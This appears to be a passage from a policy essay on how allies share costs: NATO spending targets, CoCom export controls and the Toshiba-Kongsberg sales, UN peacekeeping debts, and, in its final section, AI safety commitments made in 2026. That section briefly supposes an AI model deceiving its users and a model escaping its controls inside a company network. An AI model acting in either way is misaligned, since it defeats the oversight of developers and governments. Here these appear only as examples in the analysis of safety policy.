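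### Two per cent of what?

The next goal gave each member a definite share. NATO's defence ministers adopted a guideline of 2 per cent of GDP in 2006, and the heads of government turned it into a pledge at their Wales summit in 2014, after Russia took Crimea. But members promised only to "aim to move towards" 2 per cent within a decade, as Davidson points out. A government could keep that promise by spending slightly more each year and leave most of the increase to its successors. By 2022 only seven members had reached the target, up from three in 2014, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

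In March 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced that every ally had reported defence spending of at least 2 per cent of GDP for 2025. Ten of them had reported between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent, according to the German broadcaster DW. In July, NATO replaced the members' planned spending with their actual spending, and three of the ten fell below 2 per cent. ICDS gives the revised figures as 1.86 per cent for Czechia, 1.57 per cent for Slovenia and 1.48 per cent for Albania.

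Even the final spending figures depend on what NATO counts as defence. It includes soldiers' pensions, the military part of some mixed civilian-military projects, and coast guards or police that train and deploy as soldiers. Some of this spending, such as higher pensions for retired officers, moves a country closer to the target without adding to its present military strength.

The members further widened what counts towards the target at The Hague in 2025, when they agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Core defence, under the existing definition, makes up 3.5 per cent. The other 1.5 per cent can go to protecting networks and pipelines, strengthening bridges for heavy vehicles, preparing civilians for emergencies, or supporting the arms industry. These things may well be useful, since an army can't cross Europe on weak bridges, but governments would have paid for many of them anyway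 and can now count them towards the target. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expects 17 allies to reach the 1.5 per cent target in 2026, but only five to reach the core target.

The five NATO members expected to spend over 3.5 per cent of GDP are Lithuania, at 5.33 per cent, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. The Straits Times' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) puts the United States at 3.17 per cent, Germany at 2.69, Britain at 2.56, France at 2.22 and Belgium at 2. Slovenia is still below the old target at 1.61 per cent, though its new government plans to exceed it. Spain still opposes the new target and negotiated an exemption from it.

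The European allies and Canada will together spend 2.53 per cent of their GDP on core defence this year. To reach 3.5 per cent by 2035, their military budgets would have to grow about 3.7 per cent a year faster than their economies for nine years. That is more than the 3 per cent annual growth that the largest European allies failed to achieve after 1978.

The Hague agreement is somewhat stricter than the Wales pledge, because each member has to submit an annual plan showing how it will reach the target, and the alliance will review progress in 2029. But the deadline is 2035, and ICDS notes that many officials expect Russia to be able to challenge NATO militarily long before then, so even a member that meets the deadline could be too late.

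### Did danger or American pressure raise the budgets?

The timing of the increases suggests that danger mattered more than American pressure. European military spending had been falling for years, but in 2015, the year after Russia took Crimea, the cuts slowed sharply and 16 allies increased their budgets (*Allies Slow the Fiscal Bleed*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2016). Donald Trump, who would press the allies much harder than his predecessors, had not yet been elected. Between 2014 and 2022 the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33 per cent after inflation, or about 3.6 per cent a year. After Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, they raised it by another 54 per cent in three years, or more than 15 per cent a year.

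The effect of Trump's return to office in January 2025 is harder to see in the figures. European and Canadian spending rose by more than 19 per cent in 2025, but DW reports that it had risen about as fast the year before, when President Biden was still promising to defend every ally. Governments may already have been preparing for Trump's possible return, and the agreement at The Hague came too late to affect most 2025 budgets. His influence may be clearer in the figures for later years.

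Geography also suggests that allies spend more when they face more danger. US officials have pressed the whole alliance to spend more, but four of the five members that spend above 3.5 per cent of GDP border Russia, and the fifth, Greece, has a long-standing conflict with Turkey. Pedersen and colleagues similarly found that, between 2009 and 2019, exposed borders raised the share of income an ally spent on defence, while the size of its economy did not determine that share.

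Some allies, however, reported spending almost exactly 2 per cent, apparently to satisfy a rule rather than to match the danger they faced. Governments as differently placed as Canada, Albania and Belgium would hardly have judged independently that the threat required 2.00 to 2.05 per cent of GDP. Metro's *NAVO* (2026) reported that, before the Ankara summit in July 2026, the United States and other members pressed the countries that were still behind, and that Albania was warned it might not be allowed to host the next summit. NATO now expects Albania and Czechia to pass 2 per cent narrowly this year. This is some evidence against Davidson's view that American criticism has little effect, although losing a summit is a more specific penalty than criticism.

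The United States has also made larger threats. In June 2026 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe and said that American payments to NATO would depend on other members meeting their targets. If he meant the alliance's common funds, the threat to payments is small, because the American share is less than 700 million euros a year. The review matters far more to a country that depends on American troops.

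It may be impossible to say how much of the increase in spending came from American pressure and how much from fear of Russia. An American threat to leave frightens allies more when Russia is dangerous, and it also makes Russia more dangerous to them. The threat should therefore have the strongest effect on countries near Russia, but those countries had the strongest reasons to spend more anyway. Pressure could make more difference among distant allies, which have less to fear from Russia, but so far several of them have stopped at about 2 per cent.

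## How did Cold War states share trade restraint and peacekeeping bills?

Besides agreeing to spend money on defence, most NATO governments promised one another to give up sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in November 1949 and closed in March 1994. They also argued at the United Nations over the bills for peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo.

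### How did CoCom decide what nobody could sell?

CoCom had no treaty, and its members probably never signed any agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries started it, and West Germany, Japan and others had joined by 1953. Their officials met in secret in Paris, and no government was legally bound by their decisions.

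CoCom kept one list of weapons, one of nuclear materials, and one of industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members rarely disagreed about the first two. CoCom banned the sale of some industrial goods, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of a third group if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them. By one estimate, the number of banned items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958, partly because European members wanted more trade with the East.

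A firm that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to request an exception, which every CoCom member had to approve. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31. The United States objected to 30 of those. The low rejection rate understates how much members disagreed, since a government had little reason to submit a request it expected to lose. Governments also settled some of the hardest cases privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. A member could also declare that its national interest required a sale the others had refused, but this happened only about twelve times in thirty years.

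Under the unanimity rule, any one member could block an exception or keep a new item off the list. CoCom was therefore good at preserving restraint that everyone had already accepted, and bad at extending it. Some French officials also suspected that members blocked a rival's sale until they could make the product themselves.

### Who lost the trade?

CoCom's restraint, like the proposed oil embargo on Italy, was close to a weakest-link task because one willing supplier could undo it. Each refusal to sell also left the remaining sellers with less competition. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. The contract eventually went to a French firm, and Carter reversed his decision in April 1979. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the goods on CoCom's lists, never joined. They cooperated informally, but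 CoCom's members could not rely on them.

In the early years Western Europe and Japan gave up the most trade. Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about 1.8 billion dollars in 1949, and China had been an important market for Japan before the war, while the United States traded little with either. By the 1970s American firms were losing more, because they led the world in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the value of the exceptions CoCom approved in 1977. By then the United States, which had the strictest national controls, was asking for about half of all exceptions. The figures on exceptions cover only sales that firms tried to make, so any comparison of losses is rough.

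One dispute arose from how the United States wanted to divide the burden of restricting trade. During the Korean War, the United States and its allies had restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain thought this pointless once the war was over, since China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same rules to both countries, and most of the other allies followed. The United States kept its own embargo on China but could not make its allies keep their tighter restrictions.

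The second dispute concerned a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American technology under licence. The British, French, West German and Italian governments objected and told their firms to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

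The Europeans had a strong complaint about burden-shifting, because Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. His government replied that buying grain cost the Soviet Union foreign currency, while selling gas would earn it. That difference was real, but treating the two trades differently also spared American farmers. Britain in 1957 and the four governments in 1982 openly defied the United States, rejecting rules they had not accepted or no longer accepted, so it would be misleading to call them cheats.

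### What did Toshiba and Kongsberg sell?

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half-owned by Toshiba Corporation, broke a rule that its government had accepted. The Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to find. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two deals, one in April 1981 for four milling machines, each two storeys high, for 17.4 million dollars, and another two years later for four more, for 10.7 million. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied computers and software to control the first four.

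CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. The first four machines had nine axes, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they had two. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that the company also gave the machines a false model number. Kongsberg told its own government that the computers were for the simpler machines, and both companies got their licences.

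Two of the machines were running in a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. American intelligence first learned of the sales in 1986, according to a chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in a CIA journal. In one account of the discovery, an employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then informed CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

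The United States confronted Japan twice in 1986, and Japan denied the sales both times, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence to the other members in Paris. Norway then began a serious investigation, while Japan denied everything again. Japan started its own inquiry only after the American press had the story and Congress had taken an interest. It admitted the violation by July.

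Neither government seems to have decided to let its firms cheat. But a government can weaken a joint restraint by not checking its exporters closely, which saves money and keeps them happy. Norwegian police later found that over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba also claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for making submarine propellers. The claim was self-serving, but the police findings make it harder to dismiss.

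Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated 100 million dollars or more. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the main sale. The three-year limit for prosecuting them over the machines had passed before the police arrested them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from 1 billion to 100 billion dollars, so they show little more than that the harm probably exceeded the price of the machines.

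### Did the United States buy its allies' restraint?

A common explanation is that CoCom held together because the United States paid for cooperation and could punish states that refused. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with the East. In the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to cut off aid to countries that exported banned goods to communist states.

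The United States never carried out that threat. The allies may have complied, but OTA suggests that the United States sometimes agreed to a sale partly to avoid having to punish the ally. The president could let aid continue if cutting it off would harm American security, and an exception approved by CoCom gave him grounds for doing so.

Aid also can't explain why CoCom lasted so long. From 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid, yet the committee continued for almost forty years. West German, French and Japanese officials whom OTA interviewed in the late 1970s complained a lot about American delays but still found CoCom useful. None of the West German or French officials questioned the ban on selling weapons. Japan also got a private benefit, because it could blame CoCom if it refused to sell China ships or aircraft with a military use. According to a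 study published by the National Academies, the members adopted a policy of allowing no exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

American aid probably persuaded the allies to accept a longer embargo list in the early 1950s, and a shared fear of the Soviet Union probably preserved the shorter one. The United States still had some leverage after the aid ended. For example, a French firm needed an American licence to resell American equipment to the East. But the pipeline dispute showed that the allies would strongly resist if the United States used such powers to impose a policy they opposed.

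The threat of losing access to the American market was more effective against individual firms. In mid-1987 both houses of Congress voted for sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg, and Japan tightened its export controls in the same months. The sanctions became law in August 1988, although Reagan's government had opposed them. Norway began investigating before Congress took much notice, which suggests that a government that wanted CoCom to work could respond to evidence without such a threat. Japan apparently needed more pressure. It is hard to judge how well CoCom worked overall, because its record includes only the illegal sales that somebody discovered.

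### Why did the Soviet Union and France refuse to pay for peacekeeping?

Toshiba Machine hid its sales, whereas the Soviet Union and France publicly refused to pay parts of their UN bills. In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1961, small economies tended to fall short on their UN quotas, but these two permanent members of the Security Council caused the peacekeeping crisis.

The UN General Assembly created a force for the Middle East in November 1956, after Britain and France had joined Israel in attacking Egypt. Britain and France had vetoed action in the Security Council, so other members turned to the Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Congo operation began in 1960 with the Security Council's approval, but the Soviet Union soon turned against it, and the Assembly supported it after a Soviet veto. The Assembly divided the costs of both forces among all the members.

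The Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council could send peacekeeping forces and decide who should pay for them. If the General Assembly could do so, the Soviet veto would matter much less. France paid for the Middle East force but not for the Congo operation, which it opposed. It also denied that an Assembly recommendation could oblige a state to pay.

Opponents of the assessments also said that the states responsible for a crisis should bear its cost. According to a United Nations record of the debate, one delegate warned that aggressors would be encouraged if they knew "the whole world would pay for their actions". This is a serious argument against sharing costs, though it depends on some agreement about who the aggressor is.

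The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the two operations counted as "expenses of the Organization", which the UN Charter requires members to share. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the judges answered yes by nine votes to five. They reasoned that the Security Council had primary but not sole responsibility for peace, and that neither force was the kind of military enforcement reserved for the Council. The Assembly accepted the opinion that December, but it was advisory and the two governments still did not pay.

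Their refusal is poor evidence of free-riding, since the Soviet Union wanted the Congo operation changed or stopped. Others still had to make up the money it withheld.

### Why did the Soviet Union keep its vote?

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years, unless it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed that much, and France was about to.

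The United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule, and threatened to cut its contributions if the Assembly refused. It was then paying 37 per cent of the UN's operating budget, according to Time's *United Nations Red Green or Yellow*. The Soviet Union answered that it would have to reconsider its attitude to the UN. Applying the rule might have recovered some money, but most members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, and they spent much of the year looking for a compromise.

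When the Assembly met in December 1964, its members agreed to raise only matters that could pass without objection. Time's *United Nations in Limbo* describes them as taking no votes, so that nobody had to decide whether the Soviet Union could cast one. In August 1965 the United States gave up its demand. Its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that if other members could refuse to pay for activities they opposed, the United States reserved the right to do the same.

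The UN covered part of the gap by borrowing. In December 1961 the Assembly authorised 200 million dollars of bonds at 2 per cent interest, and the United States agreed to match what other buyers lent, up to 100 million. The UN was to repay the bonds over 25 years from its regular budget, which would have made the objectors contribute. The Soviet Union and France therefore also withheld the share of their dues that went towards repayment.

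The UN relied on voluntary contributions and on the countries that supplied troops to fund the force it sent to Cyprus in 1964. Since no member was required to pay, none could default and there was no legal dispute, but any member could enjoy the peace without paying. In 1973 the General Assembly returned to compulsory bills for a new Middle East force. It charged the permanent members of the Security Council more than their usual share and poor countries less.

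### Who owes the money now?

The United States is now the largest debtor. On 30 September 2026 it owed 1.31 billion dollars to the UN's regular budget and 2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). Its share of peacekeeping costs is 26.15 per cent, but in 1994 Congress limited its payments to 25 per cent. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) puts the debt from that limit alone at more than a billion dollars before 2025, when the United States stopped paying altogether. The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* reported that in January 2026 Venezuela had lost its vote while owing 38 million dollars, but the United States still had its vote while owing nearly 2.2 billion to the regular budget. In September the United States paid 827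 million, enough to protect its vote in 2027. Article 19 may therefore have had some effect, though an American official had said that any payment would depend on UN reform. Under the rule, a member can still stay almost two years behind indefinitely without losing its vote.

When the UN runs short of money, it delays reimbursing the countries that send soldiers, so much of this burden falls on them (casquebleu's *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*). In 2025 the UN planned to send home 13,000 to 14,000 peacekeepers, about a quarter of the total, for lack of money (TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall*). The UN's own rules made the shortage worse. If a mission spent less than its budget because members had not paid, the UN had to credit members with the unspent amount, as if it had collected the money. In mid-2026 the Assembly's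 budget committee agreed to end this practice.

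## What have states promised on AI safety, and who is paying?

Governments signed two declarations on AI safety in the autumn of 2026, but neither contains a sum of money or a formula for sharing costs. The United Nations bills its members, so anyone can see who has not paid, but no one bills governments for AI safety. To judge whether any state is doing too little, we first need to know what kind of economic good AI safety is and how much of the work one state can do on behalf of the others.

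### Is AI safety a public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that AI safety is at least partly a global public good. Its authors include researchers at Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that protection against dangerous AI crosses borders, so people abroad benefit whether or not their government has paid. If researchers in one country find a way to make AI models more reliable, engineers everywhere can use it without leaving less for anyone else. They therefore expect companies and states to spend too little on AI safety.

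The resources that go into safety work are not public goods, because two teams cannot use the same chip or engineer at once and a government can keep a testing method secret for a while. But Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread eventually, because AI researchers have usually published their papers and code openly.

They also point out that leading states may supply some AI safety without any agreement. Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when some members gain enough from a good to provide it whatever the others do. A great power might enforce safety standards because it benefits from them, which would make other countries safer too. Nuclear safety partly developed this way. The accident at Three Mile Island led the United States to improve safety at home, which later contributed to international standards.

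But a leading state will usually stop funding research too early. Suppose a research team costs 60 million dollars and has a one-in-five chance of finding a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. The method would be worth 500 million to a leading state and 100 million to each of five others. The first team is therefore worth 100 million to the leading state. A second team matters only if the first fails, so it is worth 80 million, and a third is worth 64 million. A fourth would be worth only 51 million, less than it costs, so the leading state stops at three. None of the others would pay for a fourth either, since it would be worth about 10 million to each of them. Yet it would be worth 102 million to all six states together. They would gain by funding six teams, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 49 to 74 per cent.

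One objection to the public-good view is that safety research can also make models more capable. A technique that reveals how a model reaches its answers may help an inspector find faults and an engineer build a stronger model. Blomquist and colleagues think some work, such as shutdown mechanisms and procedures for responding to incidents, is fairly easy to separate from capabilities. Research on giving models the right goals, or on supervising very advanced models, is much harder to separate. A government that keeps such results from a rival may be protecting its lead, or it may fear what the rival would do with them, and neither is free-riding. Companies can also exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work.

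Another objection is that private companies build the most capable models and do most of the work of making them safe. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could weaken these companies' responsibility for it, or discourage them from investing in it if everyone expects them to give away the results. Because companies do so much of the work, a government can leave the cost to its own companies as well as to other governments. A domestic law might then do more than a treaty. But a law in one country will not make foreign companies careful, and domestic companies may complain that it puts them at a disadvantage.

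Racing may be the larger problem. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that hesitate to spend on safety because they fear their rivals will spend the same money on offensive AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that believes this will see any rule that slows its developers as a danger, and an offer from its allies to share the costs would not change its mind. The public-good argument is therefore more convincing for research and testing than for restraint.

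### How much can one state do for the others?

Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's three categories to AI safety as a whole. They treat shared safety standards as a summation task, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link task, and scientific breakthroughs as a best-shot task. The categories fit better if we divide each task into the part that one state can do for everyone and the part that each state must do at home.

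| Task | What one state can do for everyone | What each state has to do at home |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Find a method that works (best-shot, partly summation) | Make its developers use it (weakest-link) |
| Model evaluation | Design good tests (best-shot) | Test every dangerous model (weakest-link) |
| Incident warning | Notice an attack that reaches several countries (best-shot) | Report failures inside its own companies (weakest-link) |
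| Verification of agreements | Collect and analyse evidence (best-shot) | Let inspectors in (weakest-link) |
| Restraint by developers | Nothing | Hold back its own developers (summation or weakest-link) |

Safety research is mainly a best-shot task because one good method is enough. The unsuccessful teams in the example above were still worth funding, since nobody knew in advance which would succeed. Ordinary research is also partly a summation task, because different teams find different faults in the same model and their discoveries add up.

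Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. One competent institute can design a test for everyone, but someone must still run it on each model that could cause serious harm. If twelve developers test carefully and a thirteenth releases a dangerous model untested, the other twelve's tests don't protect anyone from that model. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules.

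The frontier states, which host the developers of the most capable models, matter most. At present these are chiefly the United States and China. A country without enough chips and electricity to train an advanced model could have no rules and do little harm, so the weakest link need not be a poor or uninterested state. But some developers release models that anyone can download and alter, and people in any country may then remove the safeguards.

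Who can warn other states about an AI incident depends on where it happens. When AI agents break into outside computer systems, as some did in 2026, any victim that notices can warn the rest. If a model escapes its controls inside a company's own network, perhaps only the company and its government will know, and no other state can give the warning if they stay silent.

The Toshiba case is both encouraging and worrying for verification, because American intelligence discovered the illegal sales on behalf of all of CoCom's members, but Japan twice denied them. Verifying an agreement on AI would probably be harder than tracing machines two storeys high. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but they cannot show what the computers inside are calculating. Each government would have to give outsiders some access, and if even one frontier state refused, the others would not know what the developers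 they worry about most were doing.

Restraint is harder to classify. Suppose one American and one Chinese developer each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system, and that either accident would do great harm to both countries. The chance of at least one accident is 19 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and if both stop, to zero. This is close to a summation task, because each side's restraint makes both safer whatever the other does. Now suppose that any developer that keeps going is certain to build an uncontrollable system eventually. Restraint by one side can then at most delay that outcome, so the task is weakest-link. A government that sees the danger this second way will see little point in stopping first.

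### What does a state gain for itself?

Some of these tasks also help the provider's own AI industry. Reliability research can make products better and easier to sell. A government that tests models before release learns early what the models can do and gains experts who can advise its ministries. If other countries adopt its tests, its companies may already know how to pass them.

A state gains much less from sending a warning. A government that reports a failure at one of its companies embarrasses the company and may reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. Admitting inspectors can expose trade secrets, although the inspecting state may learn something useful. Restraint directly harms the industry, because a developer gives up a product while its competitors may carry on.

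The joint-product model therefore implies that states will promise the most on research and testing, and the least on restraint. It may also explain why so many governments speak of safety and adoption together. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and they expect AI to bring economic growth. That expectation could lead them to pay more for testing products their own citizens will buy, but it gives them less reason to pay for safety measures that would keep a profitable model off the market.

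### What have governments signed?

The present commitments differ a good deal in how much they ask and of whom.

| Commitment | Who takes part | Duties | Money or shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Government testing bodies | Cooperation on testing methods | Each government funds its own institute |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission | Requests to companies and governments | None |
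| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Disclosure, testing, shutdown mechanisms, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and 9 partners | Working groups on supply chains, security and adoption | None reported |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Talks, an alert channel, human involvement in military decisions | None announced |

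The network began as a group of national AI safety institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and covers the technical work that governments can most easily share. In Paris, governments and companies recognised that the network could help make test methods and results easier to compare and to use in different regions, but they gave it no budget and no power to inspect anyone.

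#### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call at the UN. Its official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

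The leaders who signed the Call set no deadline for any of this and named nobody to pay for the expertise that poorer countries would need. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call is not binding and creates no agency or testing regime, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported exploring the proposed institution, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

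Most of the cost of the first request would fall on American and Chinese developers, whose governments did not sign. This is burden-shifting in a narrow sense, but there is a good reason for it, because companies that create a risk and profit from it should arguably pay to test their models. Some UN members argued similarly in the 1960s that states responsible for a crisis should pay for it. The argument does not excuse the signatories from helping to pay for evaluators in countries with no such companies.

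#### The Paris Declaration

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The leaders of only five of the nine governments had also signed the Call. Both texts remain open to other signatories. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

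The firmest promises concern testing. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. Anyone could use the repository, including governments that had not signed, so it would be close to a pure public good. The declaration does not name anyone to build or pay for it.

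The states were more cautious about incident warnings. They committed in general terms to information sharing and early-warning systems, but then only recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. On restraint, developers promised to have ways of shutting down models they control, including during training, but did not promise to refrain from training or releasing any particular model. The joint-product model predicts this order, although a simpler explanation may be that technical questions are easier to agree on.

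Developers would bear most of the costs. They have to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, monitor the models, and support independent evaluation where the developers consider it appropriate. The governments have cheaper duties, such as giving whistleblowers a safe way to report dangers and clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage. Clearer liability might still make a big difference, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes abroad has a financial reason to prevent it.

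The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the most important national authority is the United States, which did not sign. If it sets lax standards, these companies could keep this promise without much effort, at least in the US.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States was more willing to lead on supply chains. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The signatories want to protect the technology, energy supplies and transport networks that AI development needs, and to rely less on suppliers they do not trust. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

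This agreement concerns the security of the industry more than the safety of its models. Members can share technology with one another and refuse it to outsiders, whereas they could hardly stop outsiders from benefiting if a dangerous model were never released. A government that might free-ride on safety therefore has more reason to join and contribute here. American leadership on supply chains and absence from Paris fit this reasoning, but President Trump has given another reason for staying out of joint rules. He said in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that openly rejects joint rules disagrees with them, even if it also saves by staying out.

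#### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the American government's name for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

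On 10 November Bessent outlined what the United States and China would discuss. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they would share testing methods and could alert each other directly to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the alert channel was working yet. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

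The channel is a contingent commitment that is harder to check than a defence treaty. An ally under attack knows at once if its partners fail to help, but China may never learn about an American incident that the United States chose not to report. One advantage of a bilateral channel is that each side can stop sending warnings if it discovers that the other has been hiding incidents, so neither can count on receiving warnings without sending any. Other countries have no such assurance, because nothing announced so far obliges either government to pass warnings on to them.

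The main result of the November meeting in Shenzhen was an understanding about AI in war. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account did include a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

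The United States and China, the two frontier states, have agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, a restraint that could lose them a military advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. A commander who waits for a human decision may lose that speed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have not explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has taken part in the decision.

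It leaves the companies free to build whatever they like. Bessent said competition over AI would continue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders' talks, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Such controls may slow a dangerous rival, but they place the burden of restraint on China alone and may make it less willing to accept shared limits.

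### Do unequal budgets show free-riding?

Since the agreements do not set shares, the budgets of the national institutes are the closest record of who is paying. Britain reportedly spends about £66 million of public money a year on its institute, and Australia about £4 million. Britain's economy is only about twice the size of Australia's, so it spends seven or eight times as much relative to GDP.

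Britain spends about £22 on its AI safety institute for every million pounds of GDP, and Australia spends about £3. NATO expects Britain to spend about £25,600 per million on defence in 2026, more than a thousand times as much as it spends on the institute. To match Britain's share of GDP, Australia would have to spend about £26 million more a year. That would be a large increase for the institute but a trivial one for the Australian budget, so the gap probably isn't because Australia can't afford to spend more.

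It could still reflect sensible specialisation. If Britain has already designed a good test, Australia gains little by designing another. The Australian institute could adapt British tests to local needs, study risks that Britain neglects, or train people in neighbouring countries. The standard format and public repository planned in Paris would support this division of labour by letting institutes build on one another's findings, but they would also make it easier for a government to use those findings and contribute nothing in return.

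Specialists normally supply something their partners lack, so if the Australian institute is a specialist, the British institute should rely on it for some work. A free rider would contribute less, and would probably spend more if Britain closed its institute. None of the commitments above divides the work among countries, so a small institute has no assigned task to be judged by. Australia's prime minister signed the Call, a request that governments spread access to evaluation, but it sets no target amount either.

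Australia may have set up its AI safety institute largely for its own purposes. A few million pounds could pay for a small group of experts who understand foreign tests and can advise Australian ministers. Giving the money to a larger institute abroad might do more to improve the best tests available to everyone, but it would leave Australia with fewer experts at home. The budget may therefore be reasonable for what Australia gets, even if it adds little to the shared work of improving tests.

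Unequal budgets are also normal in a best-shot task, but the state that does the work tends to stop too early, as in the example of the research teams. So Australia could be right not to copy the British institute and still be spending too little. Extra money for the British institute, or for a team trying a different approach, could help both countries.

Government budgets also leave out what companies spend on safety. An American developer's testers may protect people in Australia as well as any official could, but the company's customers and investors pay for that work. Crediting it to the United States would make the country's contribution look larger even if its government did nothing. It would also count tests that the company needed anyway to sell a working product.

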